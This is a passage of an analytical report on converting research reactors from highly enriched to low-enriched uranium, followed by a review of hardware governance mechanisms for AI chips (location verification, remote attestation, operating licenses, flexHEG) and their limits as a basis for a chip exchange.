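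FRM II's fuel contains up to about 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. At 50% enrichment, the replacement would need at least 5.6 g/cm³, which is too much for ordinary silicide fuel but well within the 8 g/cm³ that developers expected from uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel. When plates of that fuel began to fail in 2003, the plan for meeting the first deadline also failed. The governments could have enforced the deadline only by closing an almost new reactor, and they preferred to wait.

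The university now intends to convert directly to LEU, using solid foil. It has worked with the French manufacturer Framatome since 2019, and in 2024 the two agreed to develop industrial production. World Nuclear News reported on November 23, 2026 that Framatome had made the first two plates in their final dimensions. They contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Depleted uranium can be rolled, clad and machined in much the same way as LEU, so the plates are a good test of manufacturing, but they do not show how the fuel will behave in a reactor.

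That evidence has to come from an assembly of LEU foil plates, which is due to be irradiated in 2028. Bavaria pays for the program through a contract between the university and Framatome. The European Union contributes through several projects, one with a budget of €12.8 million.

If the test begins on time and nothing fails, FRM II might receive a license to convert between late 2030 and the end of 2034. This rough estimate assumes that irradiation, cooling, examination and analysis together take the usual 21 to 36 months, and that regulators then need their usual one to three years. Any additional test, such as a trial of a complete FRM II fuel element, would delay the license. Conversion would come at least twenty years after the first deadline, though with a much lower enrichment than that deadline required.

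### Russia's domestic reactors

The National Academies found in 2016 that Russia had converted all the research reactors it had installed outside the former Soviet Union. At home it had 41 reactors running on HEU, and the government did not regard converting them as a priority. Argus, a small reactor in Moscow, was one of the few inside Russia to convert, in 2014. Kuperman said that Russia was the only country not on course to stop using HEU in research reactors.

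Fuel technology only partly explains this. The qualified LEU fuels were good enough for all but the high-performance reactors, and Hanlon thought the new American fuel might suit some Russian designs. NNSA has also developed and tested a uranium-molybdenum dispersion fuel for the IRT, a common Russian reactor type, but has not qualified it.

The incentives that worked elsewhere are weak in Russia. Its operators get HEU from domestic suppliers, so other governments cannot pressure them by refusing an export license. The country has its own arrangements for spent fuel. It also already has nuclear weapons, so converting its reactors would not prevent it from acquiring them. The remaining reason to convert is the risk of theft, and a government that trusts its own guards may prefer to address that risk by spending money on security instead of new fuel.

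Russia had more reason to support converting reactors abroad than its own. Other governments, some in unstable regions, held the HEU in those reactors, and Russia could reduce that danger at little cost because the United States was willing to pay for much of the work.

Joint work with the United States might have changed Russia's priorities, but the two countries had suspended their cooperation on nonproliferation by 2016 as relations worsened, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a revival much less likely. Meanwhile, Russia has been bringing another HEU reactor into service, the 100-megawatt PIK near St. Petersburg, after decades of construction. Russian research reactors will probably still be using HEU long after the last American one has converted.

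### Kazakhstan's IGR

Kazakhstan has no comparable objection to converting and is working with the United States to do so, but its IGR reactor is difficult to convert because its fuel is unusual. IGR is a Soviet-era pulsed reactor built to expose fuel samples to short, intense bursts of neutrons. Its uranium is spread thinly through graphite blocks, which absorb the heat of each pulse.

This kind of fuel has plenty of room for more uranium, so it doesn't have the density problem of the high-performance reactors. But silicide plates are no use here. Developers have to make graphite fuel containing LEU and show that the reactor will still pulse safely with five times as much uranium in it.

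Kazakh specialists have developed LEU fuel for the IGR reactor as far as full-size samples. In January 2026 they showed NNSA and Argonne their graphite research, experimental fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks containing LEU, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026). The visitors also went to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant to discuss industrial-scale production. Both sides agreed to improve the production process and to calculate how far the fuel can depart from its specification before the reactor's performance suffers. The calculation matters because manufactured blocks are never exactly alike. The work is slow, and few other reactors could use the result. One that could is TREAT in Idaho, which also has graphite fuel.

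### A new American experiment with HEU

The United States planned a new civilian reactor that would use HEU while it was asking other operators to give HEU up. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment (MCRE) is a project of the Department of Energy, the reactor developer TerraPower and the utility Southern Company. It would run for six months at Idaho National Laboratory with uranium dissolved in molten salt. AIP's *Idaho Reactor Project Plans to Use Bomb-Grade Uranium* (2023) called the project a rare new civilian use of HEU in the United States.

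The experiment needs more than 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%. That is about 22 significant quantities, and more than two and a half times all the HEU that left Ukraine between 2010 and 2012.

The project's backers hope it will lead to a simple type of reactor that supplies electricity and heat with less pollution. The experiment would test whether such a reactor is safe and reliable. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, told Physics Today that reducing weapons risks had been a founding principle of the company. Kuperman acknowledged that a version using LEU instead of HEU would be bigger, cost more and produce more nuclear waste.

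Other operators had made much the same arguments for keeping HEU, and the United States had told them that the benefits for nonproliferation were worth the extra cost. Kuperman doubted that it would make such an exception for a foreign country. In April 2023 opponents objected to the department's draft environmental assessment in a submission, *Proposed Idaho Reactor (MCRE) Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023). The following month a group of nonproliferation experts asked the energy secretary to reconsider in a letter, *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023). Opponents, who included former members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and former assistant secretaries of state, warned that other countries could use MCRE as an excuse to enrich uranium to weapon grade for their own new reactors, ThePrint reported.

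The objection is mainly about precedent, because the HEU was already in storage at the Idaho laboratory, a guarded federal site, and using it there for six months would add little to the risk of theft. The influence of a precedent is hard to judge. The State Department had thought in 1986 that the American example would count for little abroad, but a bad example may have more influence than a good one, because a reluctant operator can cite it in negotiations.

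In *U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*, Kuperman recalled an earlier plan for an HEU-fueled research reactor, which President Clinton canceled in the 1990s. Kuperman attributed the cancellation to opposition to the fuel, though the reactor's projected cost of nearly $3 billion also counted against it. MCRE is far cheaper, and the objections raised in 2023 did not stop it. That December, Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *U.S. to Use Weapons-Grade Uranium in Reactor Experiment* that the Department of Energy was expected to begin work within months. The 1986 rule did not apply because it covers reactors licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the department authorizes its own.

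## What the program achieved and how to count it

By the end of September 2025, the program had converted 111 research reactors and isotope plants or confirmed that they had shut down, according to the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027. About two-thirds of the 111 are reactors that switched to LEU. Most of the rest are reactors that closed, usually for reasons unrelated to the program. None of the seven reactors that used the most HEU has converted yet.

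### What the 111 entries are

Physics Today reported the breakdown in early 2016, when the total was 95. *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) named all 107 facilities counted up to February 2021. It listed one Russian facility, FS-5, as converted, but the National Academies list it as shut down. If FS-5 is counted as shut down, the names match the 2016 figures. When the total reached 109, NNSA described it as 104 reactors and five isotope plants.

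| | Early 2016 | February 2021 | December 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors converted | 68 | 71 | 74 |
| Reactors confirmed as shut down | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| Isotope plants converted or closed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 107 | 111 |

The last column assumes that the 108th and 109th entries were both conversions. They were probably Kazakhstan's IVG.1M reactor, which was due to convert in 2021, and the Belgian isotope producer IRE, which was close to switching to LEU targets.

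The 110th and 111th entries both come from the Kyoto University Critical Assembly. The National Nuclear Security Administration counted the core that uses water as the 110th in November 2024 and the other two cores together as the 111th a year later. If Kyoto were one entry, the total would be 110. The National Academies had already listed Kyoto as two reactors in 2016, so the agency did not split it to raise its total.

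The agency's announcements describe the count loosely. The headline for the second Kyoto entry was "111th reactor conversion", although the total includes 32 reactors that closed and five plants that are not reactors. Two of the closed reactors were on the Russian icebreaker Rossiya.

A reactor also counts as converted once it has a single LEU fuel assembly. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor was counted in 1981, but its operators took three years to replace the rest of the fuel, and the spent HEU stayed on site until October 1987. An Austrian reactor received its first LEU in 1980 and finished converting in 2012. In 2016 the National Academies recommended that the program report conversions in progress, completed conversions and shutdowns separately, and treat a conversion as complete only when all the HEU has left the site.

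### How many reactors still use HEU

The National Academies counted 74 civilian reactors that used HEU in 2016 or would do so once built. Of these, 32 were in Russia. Physics Today gave a figure of 41 for Russia, which probably includes reactors that do military work. At least 12 of the 74 have since converted or closed, and IVG.1M is probably a thirteenth. That leaves about 60, or slightly fewer if the program's total omits some Russian closures.

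Other counts are much higher. GAO counted about 165 in 2009. The program has recorded only about 40 reactor conversions and closures since then, so most of the gap between 165 and 60 must come from differences in what people count, especially whether they include military reactors. Pomper and colleagues counted more than 80 for 2021, but their list includes reactors at Russian weapons laboratories and has the Oak Ridge reactor twice.

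The program's target also changed. In 2005 it planned to deal with 105 reactors by 2014. By 2014 its list had grown to 200 and its deadline had moved to 2035, partly because the National Academies had urged it to consider military reactors too. When reactors are added to the list, the number left to convert can rise even if the program converts several every year.

### Why kilograms give a different picture

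A few reactors use most of the fuel. The National Academies estimated the annual HEU consumption of the top seven:

| Reactor | HEU used per year (kg) |
|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | 120 |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Oak Ridge | 80 |
| MIR.M1, Russia | 62 |
| High Flux Reactor, Grenoble | 55 |
| FRM II, Munich | 38 |
| BR2, Belgium | 29 |
| University of Missouri | 24 |

Together they used 408 kilograms a year, or roughly 15 significant quantities. This was 80% of the total for civilian research reactors, so the total was about 510 kilograms. *HEU Fuel Cycle Inventories and Progress on Global Minimization* (2008) gave a figure of more than 750 kilograms for 2007. Consumption may have fallen by a third in between, but the two estimates may not cover the same reactors, and the later one relies partly on data from 2006.

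Converting the Advanced Test Reactor would reduce annual HEU consumption by almost a quarter but add only one reactor to the program's total. The conversions in Ghana and Nigeria added two, though each removed about a kilogram of HEU, in a core meant to last for decades.

The number of reactors and their annual fuel consumption are poor measures of how much HEU is held in critical assemblies and pulsed reactors, which use up very little fuel. Together with subcritical assemblies, they made up 33 of the 74 reactors on the 2016 list. One large critical assembly may hold more HEU than the Advanced Test Reactor uses in several years, and nearly all of that HEU is barely radioactive.

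No public total exists for the HEU held at research reactors. The worldwide civilian stock, slightly more than 60 tons in 2016, is an upper limit. The National Academies asked the program to publish a combined figure for reactor sites, which would show progress without telling anyone where the largest stocks are. (A chip exchange would face a similar choice between counting the owners who take part and counting the computing power they hand over.)

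Figures for removed material are better. By March 2021 the United States and its partners had removed or diluted 6,811 kilograms of HEU:

- 1,634 kilograms of American origin
- 2,282 kilograms of Russian origin
- 2,895 kilograms from other countries

Pomper and colleagues add that 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all their HEU. The largest single transfer, nearly 700 kilograms from the United Kingdom in 2016, equaled about a tenth of the total removed by 2021.

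Removal has slowed. The program removed more than 1,500 kilograms in fiscal year 2013, while its goal for 2027 is 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material. The remaining stocks are smaller, in countries that will not cooperate, or in a form that is hard to move. In Norway, for example, the department plans to dilute the HEU on site with mobile equipment.

HEU can remain at a reactor for decades after it shuts down. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor closed in 1991 and most of its used fuel left in 1999, but the last of its HEU reached South Carolina only in 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026). RV-1 was not among the 107 facilities on the 2021 list, so this removal would not have changed the program's total.

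### Costs, audits and what operators thought

Congress provided $37.7 million for removing nuclear material in fiscal year 2026, on top of the $143.2 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply. Dividing one year's budget by that year's conversions gives a misleading cost per conversion. In fiscal year 2025, the conversion budget was also about $143 million and the program added the two Kyoto entries, which comes to about $72 million each. But most of that money probably went toward fuel for the American high-performance reactors, none of which has converted. A fair average would have to include spending from every year since 1978, along with what operators and other governments paid.

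Auditors have been more critical of the program's management than of its purpose. In 2004 GAO found that 35 of the 66 reactors still on the program's list could have converted with existing fuels, but most of those 35 had no plans to. GAO also recommended that the Department of Energy remove HEU promptly after each conversion, and has since closed that recommendation as implemented. In 2009 GAO found that NNSA had improved security at research reactors abroad but still had problems to fix.

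The National Academies' 2016 review was harsher. It found that the program had developed new fuels without involving the companies that would have to make them, and that poor risk management had probably lengthened the schedule. The experts who reviewed the fuel work had close ties to the program, and nobody independent was reviewing the manufacturing. This supports Kuperman's complaint about mismanagement, at least for the high-performance reactors. The Academies also considered the 2035 deadline "highly uncertain", but mainly for reasons outside the program's control, such as relations with Russia.

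Operators who had converted their reactors were fairly content. In 2013 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies surveyed 33 of them, and Pomper and colleagues summarize the results. Fewer than 8% (at most two operators) thought conversion had made their reactor's overall operation even slightly worse. One-third of respondents said a change in neutron flux had affected experiments or commercial work, and one-third thought their fuel costs had risen. They rated better public acceptance of the reactor as the greatest benefit, followed by lower security costs and more room in the spent fuel pool.

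The survey is useful evidence that the program mostly kept its promise to avoid significant penalties. But it covered only operators who had already converted, which left out those with the most to lose. The center also favors ending civilian HEU use and never published the full results.

### How much would have happened anyway

The program deserves little credit for the 32 closures. The National Academies concluded that "very few" shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce HEU. Most of the reactors had become obsolete, lost their purpose or cost too much to run. Better computer models, for instance, can do some of the work that once required a critical assembly.

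Counting closures also hides a slowdown in conversions. The program did not include closures in its totals before 2004. It recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures from 2009 to 2014. The combined pace barely changed, but the number of conversions fell by half. By 2009, most of the reactors that could use an existing LEU fuel had already converted.

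Some of the converted reactors would soon have stopped using HEU anyway because they were going to close. At least 11 have shut down since converting, including the one at Georgia Tech. For these, the program prevented HEU use only in the years between conversion and closure.

The six American university reactors that GAO wrote about in 2004 provide the best evidence that the program made a difference. Only a lack of money was keeping them from converting. The Department of Energy found the money after GAO's report, and six university reactors converted between 2006 and 2009. Concern about terrorism had grown in the meantime, which may be why the department funded the conversions, but it is hard to believe that the universities would have converted in those years without the funding.

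Fuel development must have mattered too, since operators had little reason to pay for a new fuel themselves. It is less clear how much of this is due to the American program, because France, Germany and Japan ran their own research. Without the American program, they might have produced a similar fuel later, or lost interest once American HEU was easy to get.

The program probably also led to more new reactors using LEU from the start. The total leaves these out because they never need converting. HEU was the standard choice in the 1960s, but in 2016 the National Academies knew of no reactor on the IAEA's list of planned research reactors that would use it. Limits on HEU exports and the success of silicide fuel probably both contributed to the change.

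To measure the program's effect properly, researchers would need to know what each operator planned before the program made its offer, including any date for closing the reactor. They could then compare reactors that received money or fuel with similar ones that had to wait. The National Academies suggested a simpler approach, in which the program would report each year how far conversions had reduced the HEU stored at reactors and the weapon-grade fuel shipped to them. On the available evidence, the program probably caused most of the 74 conversions, or at least brought them forward by years, but caused only a handful of the closures.

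### Whether LEU is safe enough

Conversion reduces the danger only if the new fuel is much harder to use in a weapon than the old one. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued in Science in June 2024 that uranium enriched to just under the 20% limit is less safe than the law implies. They said the risk depends on quantity as well as enrichment, so governments should not treat large stocks of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as harmless.

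American officials had accepted this in 1954 with their short-lived export cap. But later security rules exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20%, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did the same in 1979. Kemp and colleagues cannot say exactly why, because the details are still classified. They suggest that regulators saw little danger because HALEU was rare, a single research reactor held too little to matter, and thieves were unlikely to rob several reactors at once.

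That reasoning still works for most converted reactors. The planned LEU core at MIT, for example, would contain about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity for LEU. The largest high-performance reactors would need much more LEU, but the American ones are on guarded government sites.

Kemp and colleagues were mainly worried about new power reactors. The Department of Energy is helping to pay for two demonstration plants that would use several tons of HALEU. The NNSA office that runs reactor conversion is also helping to supply this market and expects to have made more than seven tons of HALEU available by the end of fiscal year 2027. The office is therefore putting much more HALEU into commercial use than the small amounts of HEU it is removing from research reactors.

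The article proposed limiting power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12% enrichment. If operators kept using higher enrichments, large quantities of fuel would need the same protection as HEU, with guards who can prevent a theft instead of only detecting it early. The article also recommended that Congress order a new study by weapons laboratory experts, with an independent review because the Department of Energy has a stake in the fuel's success.

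The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. The society thought the article underrated international inspections and the practical difficulty of making a weapon from HALEU. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own.

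The safety record the society cites is good evidence about research reactors, which Kemp and colleagues had not singled out as the problem. It is much weaker evidence about power reactors that would hold far more of the material. The society's argument against acting alone is stronger, because other suppliers could still sell HALEU if only the United States observed a limit. Outsiders cannot settle the technical dispute because much of the relevant information is secret.

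Both sides wanted NNSA to assess the risk. Hruby replied in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025) that the agency had regularly done so, mostly in classified reports, and was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies study. Lyman has continued to press for stricter protection, and argued in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) that governments had not adequately considered the terrorism and proliferation risks of switching power reactors to HALEU.

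A 12% limit would be very hard to apply to research reactors. Replacing 93% fuel with 12% fuel multiplies the required uranium density by almost 7.8, compared with 4.7 for ordinary LEU. An HEU fuel with 0.9 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter would need a replacement with at least 7.0, while the silicide fuel that made many conversions possible reaches only 4.8. Many converted reactors could not run on 12% fuel without a larger core.

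## AI chips with governance mechanisms and what could be supplied

Reactor operators could give up HEU only once there was a qualified LEU fuel that worked in their reactor. A chip exchange also needs a substitute, either a chip with governance mechanisms or a device that adds them to an existing chip. Engineers have proposed many such mechanisms, but none has been through anything like fuel qualification.

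Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating. Most of the currently deployable mechanisms, such as export controls, cloud companies' billing records and inspections, work from outside the chip. The four mechanisms in the table work in or beside the chip, and Ansari rated none of them currently deployable.

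| Mechanism | What it does | Basic version | Version that resists physical tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification by signal delay | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation | Shows what software a chip ran | Near-term | Requires R&D |
| Operating license | Slows or stops a chip unless someone renews its license | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure (flexHEG) | Checks a chip's work against rules and can block it | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |

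### Location verification by signal delay

The chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

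If a chip sold to a data center in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it must be within 900 kilometers of that server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to check again. GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant in which neighboring systems keep checking that they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group.

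The check consists of a few short messages, so it should hardly slow the chip. Estimates of its cost have become less optimistic. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of a software-only system at less than $1 million. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET probably had a bigger system in mind, since it recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even after resale, that a certified third party run the servers, and that inspectors follow up suspicious results.

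CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspection and signal delay met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, said in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay.

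The method still has serious limits, which CSET thinks have had too little attention. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key and use it to answer from another device. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

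Even a perfect location check would only give investigators a lead on a smuggled chip, and would not stop anyone from using it. It also would not reveal who is using a chip over the internet from another country, which is why the US government has separate rules on remote access.

A simple version is already in use, so it is further along than Ansari rated it in April. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips and relies partly on signal delay. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The people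 now running those chips are unlikely to install the tool.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a chip produces signed evidence of the software it is running, which someone elsewhere can check. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, already has the basic parts:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware, and this check is called secure boot.
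3. The chip records which software is loaded and signs the record with its key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an extension of this that two companies were working on. A second key signs the code and data that the owner loads later, so an auditor who receives the full logs can confirm how the owner trained a particular model.

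Attestation can show that an approved program ran, but it does not stop the owner from running another and leaving it out of the logs. The auditor therefore also has to account for the rest of the chip's working time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a permanent form of secure boot could make the chip log every job. The paper still regards identifying models and data that an owner has disguised as a problem.

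The loss of performance comes mainly from encryption, which protects the data and the records in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything that passes over each type of connection would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for the link to the rest of the server, 3% for the faster links between chips and 11% for the chip's own memory. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the loss. A bigger limitation is that attestation on these chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several of them in April 2026, according to Ansari, and developers train the most advanced models on thousands of chips.

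An owner who has the chip in hand can attack it physically, for instance by disturbing its power supply while it checks a signature. Nvidia designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers from one another, rather than to resist attacks by the chip's owner. Similar products have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Some products have improved a lot, though. Apple's secure boot was easy to bypass in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on iPhones that haven't been updated for years.

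### Operating licenses that expire

An operating license lets a chip work for a limited time or number of calculations. Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, in which each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks as it works. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a license that contains it. The chip checks the signature against a key permanently written into its circuits. Because the number changes each time, nobody can reuse an old license. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops working. In another design, from the research organization RAND, the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance.

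The license prevents long-term use by anyone the authority refuses, including a thief, but it doesn't show the authority what the chip has been doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining licenses with attestation, so that an owner gets a new license only after attestation has shown that earlier work followed the rules. Licenses would also make chip owners depend on regular renewals, much as BR2's operator depends on deliveries of American HEU.

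The circuits take up little room. Petrie's design spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That totals about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks should have little effect on speed while the license is valid. Mistakes would be a more serious problem, because one late license renewal could halt a job running on thousands of chips.

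Because there are many blocks, an attacker has to defeat a large number of them. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defenses each block needs against electrical attacks. The licensing authority is another weak point, since anyone who stole its signing key could issue licenses for every chip.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing chip features has a commercial precedent. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add a simple license requirement to existing chips, though only with the manufacturer's help. A version that resists a determined owner's attempts to bypass it needs years of work. Politics may be the greater obstacle, because few governments will want to let a foreign authority switch off their data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the owner's country would issue the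 licenses and the other side could monitor them but not veto them.

### A guarantee processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the governance mechanism from the AI chip. In this design, called flexHEG, a small second chip acts as a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips.

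The guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules. It can then sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations" without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange encrypted messages, so the statement can cover a job that uses thousands of chips. The owner alone might set the rules, or a group of governments might have to agree on them. The processor can also block work that breaks the rules. It could require new firmware every three months, for example, and shut the chip down if the owner did not install it.

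Sensors in the enclosure monitor for drilling, unusual temperatures and other signs of intrusion. If they detect any, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign valid statements. It may also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The sensors work independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

Of the four mechanisms, flexHEG would prove and prevent the most but also put the heaviest demands on a data center. Encrypting the links between chips could use about 3% of the chips' computing power. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving gaps that tools could fit through. Technicians can't open it for ordinary repairs, so a large enclosure would need spare chips inside. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical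 conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest US government rating for this kind of physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a laboratory that needs a month to open one enclosure poses little threat, while one that can open a thousand in that time could equip a data center.

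Petrie and colleagues wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, though they expected early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. The prototype they mention only measures a chip's power use, and a year later Ansari still rated the design as requiring R&D. A full version by 2027 looks very unlikely.

### New chips or retrofits

Building a mechanism into new chips offers the best security, because signals that never leave a chip are hard to intercept or alter, but it is slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Newer chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in developing the most advanced models. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the whole changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.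 Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 years to reach wide use.

The calculation assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Older chips would continue to run but would make up a small share of the total. Part of the problem would therefore shrink without an exchange if the new chips were governed, whereas some research reactors could have used HEU for decades more if nobody had intervened. Some of the problem would remain, because training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. Chips too weak for the most advanced work in 2030 might still train models that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

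A retrofit avoids most of the wait. An engineer could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replace the network card that handles traffic between servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems. A retrofitted enclosure could include capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge if someone breaks in. But an owner can detach added hardware more easily than built-in circuits, and a network card handles only the data that leaves the server.

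Baker and colleagues describe retrofits that only take measurements. Network taps record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors record the chips' power use. Separate, trusted computers check whether these records match the work the owner has declared. Covering every chip would take millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave larger margins of error. Tapping all the traffic between chips would also require changes to proprietary hardware close to the chips or in the same package.

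Baker and colleagues still see advantages in keeping the two kinds of hardware apart. Replacing a separate device can fix a flaw in it, but a flaw in an AI chip's circuits usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. They warn that mechanisms built into the chips may therefore require replacing millions of them. For example, they calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also say that existing security features might be good enough.

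This warning also applies to a chip exchange. If the governed chips turned out to have a serious flaw, their owners would have to exchange them again and might resist, as Kuperman expected reactor operators to do if asked to convert twice. Thorough testing before the exchange would reduce the risk, but the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

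A program that started now could supply location software, a limited form of attestation, and inspections to back them up. None of this requires replacing an H100, which already contains the necessary key. Exchanging whole chips makes more sense for older models without such a key, or later, once manufacturers sell chips with stronger mechanisms. Until then, a retrofit would often achieve as much as a replacement.

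### What danger remains in a governed chip

LEU stays hard to use in a weapon even without guards or inspectors. A chip with a governance mechanism can do the same calculations as one without, so if the mechanism fails, the owner has an AI chip with its full computing power. An exchange that supplied newer chips could even leave a dishonest owner better equipped than before.

One failure can also affect many chips. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would affect a whole production run, and a stolen signing key could unlock every chip that relied on it. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, chips need secret firmware to run, and tampering with a chip destroys its only copy. A single employee who leaked the firmware would make that protection useless on all the chips. By contrast, a country that wants to enrich its LEU has to process every kilogram. Physically altering chips is similarly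 laborious, and Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do so for thousands of them one at a time.

A chip with only location verification keeps working at full speed after it stops responding to location checks. If a chip requires an operating license, it becomes nearly useless to a thief once the license expires, unless the thief can defeat the mechanism. Of these mechanisms, licensing comes closest to the protection LEU provides, but it is also the one owners have most reason to fear.

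Ansari argues that governed chips do not have to be tamper-proof. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the mechanism has to cost more than following the rules. For states, tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear safeguards are similar in a country with its own enrichment plant, where inspectors try to detect any further enrichment of LEU in time to respond.

Inspectors might have less time to respond with chips than with uranium, because a freed chip is ready to use immediately. This matters less for the large-scale projects that Baker and colleagues want to monitor, which involve thousands of chips running for several months. An inspector who found broken seals in the first few weeks could still raise the alarm before the work was finished. But running a model that someone else has already trained takes far less time and far fewer chips, so the alarm might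 come too late.

A mechanism's rules can also become outdated even if the mechanism works perfectly. The 20% enrichment limit has lasted since the 1950s, but a fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. Owners could also evade a limit by dividing the work. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and according to a study that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise such a job as 58 separate ones of 10²² operations each. FlexHEG is meant to deal with both problems, because its processors can track a job across many chips and accept new rules. However, whoever controls those updates could also impose rules that the owner did not agree to when accepting the chip.

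## The terms of a chip exchange

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to proposing a chip exchange. Ungoverned chips would still be in use after new ones had to include a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of these older chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries. After that, "some fraction of these chips could hopefully also be recalled" for retrofitting. They do not say how large the fraction would be, who would pay or what owners would get in return.

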